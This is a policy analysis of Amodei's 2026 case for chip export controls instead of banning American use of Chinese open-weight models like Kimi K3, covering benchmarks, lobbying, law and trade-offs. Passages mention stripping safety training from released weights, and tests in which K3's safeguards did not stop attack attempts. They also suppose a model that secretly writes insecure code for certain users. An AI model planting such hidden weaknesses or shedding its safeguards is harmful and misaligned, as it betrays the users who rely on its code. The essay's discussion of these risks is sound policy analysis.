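# Chip export controls or bans on use: Anthropic's 2026 argument about Chinese open-weight models

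## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, Trump administration officials discussed whether to restrict American companies' use of open-weight AI models from China, which their developers had published for anyone to download. Most of the US technology industry objected. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also opposed a ban but did not join the industry's protest. He argued that the United States should deny China advanced chips instead. Chip export controls restrict the hardware that Chinese companies need to train models, while a ban on use applies only after a model has been trained.

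### Weights, compute, licences and distillation

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and predicts the next piece of text. A developer trains the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. Training is slow and expensive, but it produces a file that can be stored easily. The weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the July dispute, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

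The leading American developers mostly don't release their models' weights. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI sends a request, the company runs the model on servers it controls, and the customer receives only the answer. The company can therefore watch for misuse, block a user, tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. Governments can also make use of this control. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, pressured Anthropic into withdrawing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

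A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up these powers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits and risks. Users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its maker, and adapt it to their own tasks, and nobody else can change their copy or switch it off. They can also remove its safeguards, since training a model to decline harmful requests is often easy to undo with access to the weights, and they can pass copies to people whom no one monitors. The weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that made K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together, so many firms will rent K3 from a cloud company that hosts it. Proposals for a ban therefore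 tend to cover hosting as well as use.

Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The best-known designer of these chips is the American firm Nvidia. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable) takes a huge amount of compute in one long effort. Running the finished model takes far less for each answer, but the total grows with the number of users. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

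An export licence is a government's permission for a sale abroad. US rules often require sellers of advanced chips to apply for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the buyer. The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Axios (2026) wrote in *White House draws new AI line on China* that listing a Chinese AI developer would effectively cut off US access to it. That effect would be partly indirect, since the list formally governs what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

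Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student comes close to the teacher's behaviour with much less compute than training from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Because the method needs only the teacher's answers and not its weights, a competitor can also distil a closed model by opening customer accounts. Amodei and the White House use "industrial-scale distillation" to mean doing this in bulk, against the terms of use.

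### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. At first it offered the model only through its own apps and servers, but it promised to release the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model to date, although only 16 of its 896 "experts" (sub-networks that specialise during training) are active at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the release page, concedes that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users will notice the gap. The order varied on individual tests. The table gives some of Moonshot's published scores, with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for comparison.

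| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, relative rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

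Moonshot's table deserves some caution because the company chose the tests, ran K3 on several of them inside its own coding software, and took many of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards. Some of Fable 5's results also include answers from the weaker Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses a request. Still, K3 scored 67.3 on DeepSWE with different software, almost the same as with Moonshot's, and independent testers soon placed the model about where Moonshot had. On 17 July the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its general index with a score of 57, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.

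K3's most favorable result came from Arena, which asks people to compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Axios reported on launch day that developers there preferred K3 to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website or app that users see (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

K3 did much worse at hacking, the ability that most worried security officials. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.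 In another test, a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI and CAISI ran a small set of tests and called the results preliminary.

Press accounts made much of the price, and here the comparison depends on the rival. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and $15 per million tokens of output, up from $4 for the output of its previous model. Artificial Analysis worked out an average cost for each task on its index:

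- Claude Opus 4.8: $1.80
- GPT-5.6 Sol: $1.04
- Kimi K3: $0.94
- GLM-5.2: $0.32
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model: $0.04

K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was expensive for a Chinese model. It stood out because companies would soon be able to run a model of this quality on hardware of their choice.

K3 also upset American assumptions about how far behind China was. According to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026), American policymakers had been reassured by estimates of six to twelve months, and in April CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Other measures had already shown a smaller gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January, and AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months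 on hacking tasks before it tested K3. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) later counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal score to the release of the open model's weights, and got 95 days for K3. By the same count, Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model had reached its level, which puts Chinese open-weight models about three months behind the public frontier.

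### From the first reports to Amodei's post

On Monday 20 July, Axios (2026) reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that K3 had revived efforts inside the government to restrict Chinese models. Its unnamed sources described several attempts from the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, and had circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against their models. Security agencies had considered a public warning. The White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these, but some of them had since left the government.

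There was no single proposal for a ban, and some of Axios's sources expected no formal ban at all, only purchasing rules and pressure on companies that used Chinese models. The New York Times later reported a similar range of options, which The Decoder summarised: sanctions, a trade blacklist, a bar on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, and limits on what federal agencies could use. The proposals targeted Chinese models in particular, and nobody in Washington was pushing to ban all open-weight models, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

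That week the White House began to separate the two questions in public. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation. The administration also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by covert distillation, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions.

The industry responded on Friday 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. The signatories compared open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. They argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, keep developers and cloud providers competing, and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier.

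The signatories conceded that developers cannot control a model's weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they rejected a ban. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They asked the government to widen access to compute for startups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, they wanted narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction and no sweeping limits on the technique.

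The letter does not contain the words "China" or "Chinese". It argues for open weights in general, and much of its argument would apply equally well if every open model came from an American company. It leaves largely unanswered the question before the administration, which is whether Chinese models carry a risk of their own. The letter also takes no position on chip exports.

Twenty-five organisations signed the original version. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, as well as open-model developers such as the French company Mistral, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and the Linux Foundation. Arena, whose rankings had done much for K3's reputation, also signed. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, did not sign at first but joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, OpenAI before Google. Willison (2026) reported 235 companies in *Open letters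 about AI development* on 2 August. A day later, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's copy of the letter, put the count at more than 270. Amazon and SpaceX had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

Anthropic's absence drew criticism, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on Monday 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not address his main worries. He called instead for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing. Moonshot released K3's weights the same day, as it had promised.

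## Amodei's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic published Amodei's post under the title *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei described two dangers, which he called "nightmare scenarios", and judged each policy by whether it would reduce one of them. His case for preferring chip controls to a ban on use rests mainly on the danger he ranked first, and it has four premises:

1. The gravest danger is that an authoritarian government builds AI models more powerful than America's and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people.
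2. This danger does not depend on whether the developers publish the weights, or on whether American companies use the models.
3. How powerful a model can be depends on the compute available to train it.
4. China cannot make enough advanced chips of its own.

Amodei concluded that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". Denying China those chips would therefore address the danger directly. A ban on use would not, because Chinese developers could still train whatever models their hardware allows.

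### An authoritarian lead in AI

Amodei wrote about authoritarian governments in general, though he said the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was clearly the most capable threat. To show that officials shared his concern, he quoted the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment and Vice President Vance, who had warned in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. The quotations don't explain why a lead in AI would give a government lasting power.

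In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagined an AI system equal to a country of 100 million geniuses. Its government could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on intelligence. He thought a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that autocrats have always needed human enforcers to carry out repression and that AI could free them from that limit. Both arguments concern systems much stronger than those of mid-2026. Amodei thought such systems were likely within a year or two if progress continued. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept the drawbacks of chip controls now.

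The premise about open weights is easier to accept. Amodei's example was a model that developers train in secret and give only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. American companies would not run it, so a rule about American companies could not affect it. If the model were published, outsiders could at least study it and prepare for it.

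Still, Amodei's claim that it is "certainly irrelevant" whether US businesses use Chinese models is stronger than what Anthropic had written two months earlier in *2028*. That paper described competition on four fronts and ranked model capability first, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. But it also warned that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and spreading cheap, subsidised models abroad. On that view, it matters somewhat who uses Chinese models. The two positions are compatible if the danger from commercial adoption is separate from the military danger and smaller, but Amodei did not draw that distinction in July.

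The argument depends most on its premise about compute. This premise relies on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more compute. Amodei illustrated this with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent, so each further gain of 20 percentage points multiplies the training cost by ten.

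Amodei wrote that essay because DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost, which seemed to weaken the case for controlling chips. He replied that the whole field keeps finding more efficient methods, and guessed that they cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of about four each year. If a new method halves the cost of the 40 percent model, developers spend the saving on a stronger model instead of buying fewer chips. American companies would soon adopt DeepSeek's methods too, and with more chips they could take them further.

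This reasoning assumes that efficient methods spread. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's compute could match that rival by using its compute ten times as efficiently and keeping the method secret. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies find improvements of about that size "every once in a while", so by his own account "cannot" is too strong and "is unlikely to" would be safer. Anthropic had partly answered this objection in *2028*, arguing that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so the side with more chips should also find more of these methods.

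In July, Amodei mentioned China's limited domestic chip capacity in only one clause. In May, Anthropic had cited an analysis of company roadmaps that projected Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

The argument also depends on the controls working, which Amodei did not list as a premise. In 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought smuggling on that scale would be very difficult, because $10 billion of trade, unlike $1 billion, can hardly escape notice. By July 2026 he was calling smuggling "rampant". Controls can be worth having even if some chips get through, but the conclusion that China cannot overtake the United States depends on how many do.

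### Misuse and misalignment

Amodei's "secondary concern" was that criminals or terrorists may use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act on aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights did matter for this concern, because developers lose control of open-weight models. These models may therefore carry a higher risk than closed ones, whichever country they come from.

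He still thought a ban on use would not address the danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A terrorist group can download the weights even if American companies are banned from using them.

That is a good answer on misuse, but it doesn't cover misalignment. A model that behaves in ways nobody intended can harm a law-abiding company, and a ban would protect American companies from that risk. Anthropic itself had raised similar risks on 2 December 2025, when Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, submitted testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), listed data security, privacy, censorship, political bias and "misaligned behavior" among the risks of Chinese models. Most of these risks fall on ordinary users, and Amodei's sentence about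 bad actors doesn't address them.

Amodei's concern about misuse also explains much of his disagreement with the open letter Nvidia had published. He accepted much of the letter's case on access, competition and customers' control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, had shown.

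Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares many of Amodei's worries about AI, was less alarmed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argued that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will clamp down after the first small attack. But he admitted that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. Amodei wanted testers to examine each capable model before release, so that nobody would have to settle such questions in advance.

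The table shows what Amodei claimed in July for each measure.

| Measure | Authoritarian lead | Misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | No effect, since use by US businesses is irrelevant | No effect, since bad actors are unlikely to be US businesses |
| Chip controls | The most efficient and direct way to block it | Indirect help, by hampering the training of models beyond the reach of US law |
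| Action on distillation | Helps, by closing a partial way round the chip controls | No claim |
| Mandatory testing | No claim | The best way to address it, provided that testing is global |

Amodei had good reason to leave the last cell under "authoritarian lead" empty, because a government that secretly trains a model for its army will not submit it for testing. He conceded that even testing for misuse risks would need the CCP's agreement. He thought the CCP might agree because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

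### Overtaking the United States or staying a few months behind

Amodei argues that China cannot surpass the United States without American chips, and that distillation won't give it equal or better models either. He concedes that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to "within a few months" of the American frontier.

Most of the evidence since July concerns Amodei's concession and supports it. Kimi K3 and its successor stayed about three months behind the public frontier, which shows how close Chinese developers can keep. Their results don't refute the strong claim, since neither model took the overall lead.

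A Chinese developer could refute the strong claim only by taking the overall lead without American chips. A lead built on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would count as a failure of enforcement, which Amodei could cite as a reason for tighter controls. His claim is therefore hard to test while Chinese companies still use American hardware. Anthropic's paper *2028* cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were training theirs on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Testing is also hard because public rankings cover only released models, and the model Amodei feared most is one that its developer would keep secret.

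The concession weakens the argument more than it first appears to, because Anthropic had earlier treated a gap of a few months as a bad outcome in itself. The May paper describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, the United States has tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up its own adoption of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company makes a leap in 2028 comparable to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed security experts in April 2026, China doesn't reach the same level until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to repair their software and agree on rules.

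In the worse version, the United States has left the loopholes open and loosened its controls. Chinese models are "only a few months" behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and Chinese companies sell cheap models and data centres across the developing world.

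By this standard the strong claim could be true and the United States could still end up in the worse version. Amodei also worried about parity in 2025, when he wrote that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to AI's military uses, and might go on to take a commanding lead. According to the transcript of an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider 2025), he also feared that if the two countries were neck and neck, each would find it rational to keep pushing the technology forward. Anthropic's *2028* adds that companies in a close race would skip precautions and that governments would hesitate to regulate them.

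The case for tighter chip controls therefore depends on whether they can widen the gap from about three months to more than twelve, which is harder than stopping China from taking the lead. Anthropic cited an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guesses, a developer with one eleventh of the leader's compute would need roughly 1.73 years, or 21 months, to reach the leader's present level (4^1.73 ≈ 11). That is within Anthropic's range. But the calculation assumes that the laggard gets no additional chips and does not use distillation, and either could shorten the delay considerably.

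### Whether Anthropic had "consistently advocated" these measures

Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated" all three of his measures. This is accurate for chips but less accurate for distillation, which the company took up later. It is also accurate for mandatory testing, except for a gap in that advocacy.

Amodei's position on chips hardly changed in 18 months. In January 2025 he called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. If the controls succeeded, he expected a "unipolar world" in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI, at least for a time. If they failed, he expected a "bipolar" one. He also wanted to ban exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules still allowed.

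In December 2025, Chhabra told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor within American control that could let the CCP close the gap. He said the best American designs were about four times as capable as China's best chips, and that manufacturers produced probably about a hundred times as many of them. He urged the administration to resist pressure to allow sales of H200-class chips. He also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, including its servicing, and for rules on remote access to compute.

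The government allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers the following month. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He made the same case later that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. Quartz quoted his statement that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the CCP, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a passage in which he named China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. In June, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

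The same January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also supports Amodei's statement that he had long held both worries, though it arranges them differently. It lists five kinds of risk, including AI systems with hostile aims of their own, destructive misuse by terrorists and others, and the seizure of power by a dictator or a company. In July he made the seizure of power by authoritarian governments his primary concern and combined hostile AI systems and destructive misuse into his secondary one.

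Anthropic's record on distillation starts later. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei expressly took no position on reports that the company had distilled Western models, and he accepted its account of its training. He discussed technical defences against distillation in his interview a few days later. By December, Chhabra was accusing Chinese labs of using the method to "freeload" on American investment. None of his four recommendations mentioned distillation, although he did ask Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models. In May 2026, Anthropic went further and suggested that Congress make distillation attacks illegal.

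Of the measures in Amodei's argument, mandatory testing is the one Anthropic hasEndorsed longest, though with the clearest interruption. In June 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked the US government to require external red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) before developers release advanced AI systems. In March 2024 the company wrote that it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models. In 2025 it asked for less, supporting laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, such as California's SB 53. Chhabra's testimony that December fits this period, since he proposed voluntary standards that would urge developers to test their models. Amodei explained in June 2026 that the company had decided "the right approach at that time was transparency", because nobody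 yet knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers.

In June 2026 Amodei again called for mandatory testing, this time with the government able to block a release. His explanation for the change was reasonable, but by his own account Anthropic did not press for mandatory testing in 2025.

### Earlier statements on limiting open weights

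At the end of the post, Amodei qualified his denial, saying that Anthropic had not advocated a ban on open-weight models "as a category". None of these earlier statements contradicts him, but several favour measures short of a ban.

The clearest is Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). The company wrote that the vast majority of AI systems, perhaps all of them, were then safe to release openly, but that full openness at the frontier might later be hard to reconcile with safety. If more capable models turned out to risk catastrophe, developers would have to adjust "the norms of what is openly disseminated at the frontier". Before publishing the weights of a model capable of serious misuse, a developer would have to train it to refuse harmful requests and make sure further training could not undo the refusals. That is hard to guarantee, so this condition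 could in practice keep the most dangerous models closed. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "not an impartial actor", because it mainly sells proprietary systems, and wanted independent bodies to develop the tests.

Chhabra's testimony is closer to the July 2026 dispute because it concerned Chinese models in particular. Chhabra wanted the United States and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for trusted AI, patterned on the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecommunications. He expected the standards to produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied markets. Like a ban on use, the standards would have affected demand for finished models, though they would not have prohibited anyone from using a Chinese one.

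Anthropic was also lobbying on the subject in the days before the post. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The headline went further than the article, which mentioned no request for a ban. Critics still accused Anthropic of seeking one, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) named the White House adviser David Sacks among them.

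In his August article, Alexander called Anthropic's position ambiguous. Amodei had praised open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Alexander did not think Amodei had addressed this. Amodei's proposals imply an answer. With the power he proposed in June, the government could stop any developer within reach of the law, American or Chinese, from publishing the weights of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic could support blocking one open-weight model after another in this way without ever advocating a ban on all of them.

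## What a ban on use would do, and what chip controls do about released models

The measures American officials discussed in July 2026 would have applied to different groups. A ban on company use would apply to any American firm that ran a Chinese model, wherever it got the weights. Hosting liability would make cloud companies that run such models for customers pay for a security breach. Procurement limits would apply only to government bodies and their suppliers.

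### What became of the proposals

According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Congress had enacted only procurement limits by September 2026. Its defence bill of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Seven senators wanted the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models more widely, and cited the programme that removed the Chinese firm Huawei's equipment from American phone networks.

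The executive branch did less than its officials had threatened. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions and Entity List designations. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had listed none of the Chinese developers by mid-October and was not pursuing a blanket ban. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that still described Chinese open-weight models as widely used across the American economy.

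Some of the restraint was political. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had publicly opposed export controls on open-weight models as early as August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The law was also an obstacle. Stout (2026) reviewed the powers the government might use in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. An Entity List designation would not stop Americans from downloading a company's models. The export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get free, and even the January 2025 controls on model weights exempted published models, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The president's emergency economic powers have an exemption for "informational materials", which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment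 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment.

Stout thought restrictions on services and transactions had the best chance of surviving in court. If so, a rule about paid hosting is more likely to survive than a rule about downloading a file.

### The case for restricting Chinese models

The House report opens with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their products threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. According to Sharma, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. The House Homeland Security Committee feared that the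 same thing was happening with Chinese models, and found that much of their use was already hard to track.

This is a good argument for acting early. The longer companies have built on a technology, the more it costs to remove, so a ban would do the least damage now.

Sharma shares the worry about dependence but thinks the comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves. A downloaded file keeps working whatever its maker does, and a ministry that runs a Chinese model today could retrain on an American one next quarter. Sharma says users come to depend on the next release instead. China made this worry more concrete in October 2026 by proposing new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) read the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of models, although it had not yet done so.

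If Beijing stopped the release of new open-weight models, American companies would be left with ageing ones. A ban on use would immediately take away both old and new models. The House committee found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. A ban would therefore make sense as insurance against dependence only if dependence were deepening quickly or American developers were about to offer such an alternative.

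Hidden behaviour is a better reason for a ban. The House committee warned that Chinese models may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model might write insecure code for certain users and sound code for everyone else. Testing, Amodei's preferred remedy for dangerous models, would not protect a company from a fault that the tests miss, but not running the model would. The argument is strongest for procurement, because the Pentagon loses little by using an American model and a hidden fault in its systems could be disastrous. A startup that uses K3 to design web pages runs a much smaller risk and would pay more to avoid it.

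Data security and censorship, which Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had raised in the Senate in December 2025, are weaker reasons to ban open weights. Companies send their documents to a Chinese firm when they use Moonshot's own servers, but not when they run K3 on their own hardware, so the sensible rule would restrict Chinese-hosted services and leave downloaded models alone. Censorship matters when people use a model for news or teaching, but hardly at all when they use it to write software. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to answer questions that its maker trained it to avoid.

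Chinese companies also benefit from the use of their open models. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so an American cloud company may have to pay to offer a model that is nominally free. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled in the weeks after K3's release, and describes how Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business. The House committee said that Beijing was using open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the "monetization phase" had begun. Zixuan Li, who runs product development at Z.ai, acknowledged part of this in a November 2025 interview that Lawfare quoted in July, saying that companies had to be open "right now for people to use our models".

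Stout doubted that the strategy could pay off in the way its critics feared. A company that sells below cost to ruin its rivals needs to raise prices later, which is hard once customers have a permanent free copy. This objection holds for the weights but is weaker for hosting, cloud services and chips, where a supplier can still raise prices.

### Who a ban would reach

Amodei replied that the people most likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses. His reply counters the misuse argument for a ban on company use, but it doesn't rule out limits on hosting. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argued that criminals would have to download a dangerous model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

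"Have to" is too strong, since people can get the weights in other ways and foreign companies rent out servers. MacCarthy admits that facilities abroad are the real gap in enforcement. But few criminal groups own the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3. If American hosts refused to run it, such a group would have to find a willing host abroad, buy hardware or use a weaker model. Each option takes time and money and raises the risk of getting caught. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models and would outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment.

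Amodei does not address dependence or influence in his reply. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic had counted global distribution as a front in the competition with China, but it was mainly concerned about the spread of Chinese models in other countries.

An American ban would not apply in Malaysia or Egypt. It could even slow AI adoption in the United States, another of the fronts the paper identifies, by depriving American startups of cheap and capable models.

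Still, American use of Chinese models affects competition abroad. American programmers who build tools around a Chinese model make it more attractive everywhere, and American hosts that pay for a licence add to its developer's income. Amodei could answer that Chinese developers are short of chips rather than money, so extra income would pay for little additional training. That answer depends on how well the chip controls work. If Chinese companies can buy smuggled chips or rent chips abroad, money from American customers helps pay for them. American use would then matter even to the danger Amodei ranks first, although he called it irrelevant.

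Several people who worry about Chinese influence would rather compete with Chinese models than ban their use. Sharma wants the United States to offer good open models together with affordable compute and finance. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants it to make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. The House report first recommends an American alternative, then tracking the models in use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction and agreeing rules with allies. A ban on use is not among the headings of its recommendations, although few official documents are as hostile to Chinese models.

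### Chip controls after publication

Chip controls have no effect on weights that are already published, which nobody can withdraw. The controls can only slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the current one a Chinese company can run.

In September, the lawyer Joe Khawam argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints". The article opens with a case where the government had such a chokepoint. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

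One directive to Anthropic was enough because the company ran the models itself, but no directive could have done the same to K3 after 27 July. A government can still intervene with an open-weight model at three points: the supply of chips before training, the release, and the large platforms and data centres that distribute or run the model afterwards. Chip controls cover the supply of chips and some of the data centres.

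Suppose a Chinese developer published a model of K3's size a month ago, and testers have now found it can break into well-defended company networks. Thousands of people have copies, and some have trained away its safeguards. The table shows what each measure could still do. The last column covers a different case, in which the model plants weaknesses in the code it writes for its users.

| Measure | Criminals can use the model to break into networks | The model plants weaknesses in its users' code |
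|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Little, since criminals ignore it | Protects American companies that obey it |
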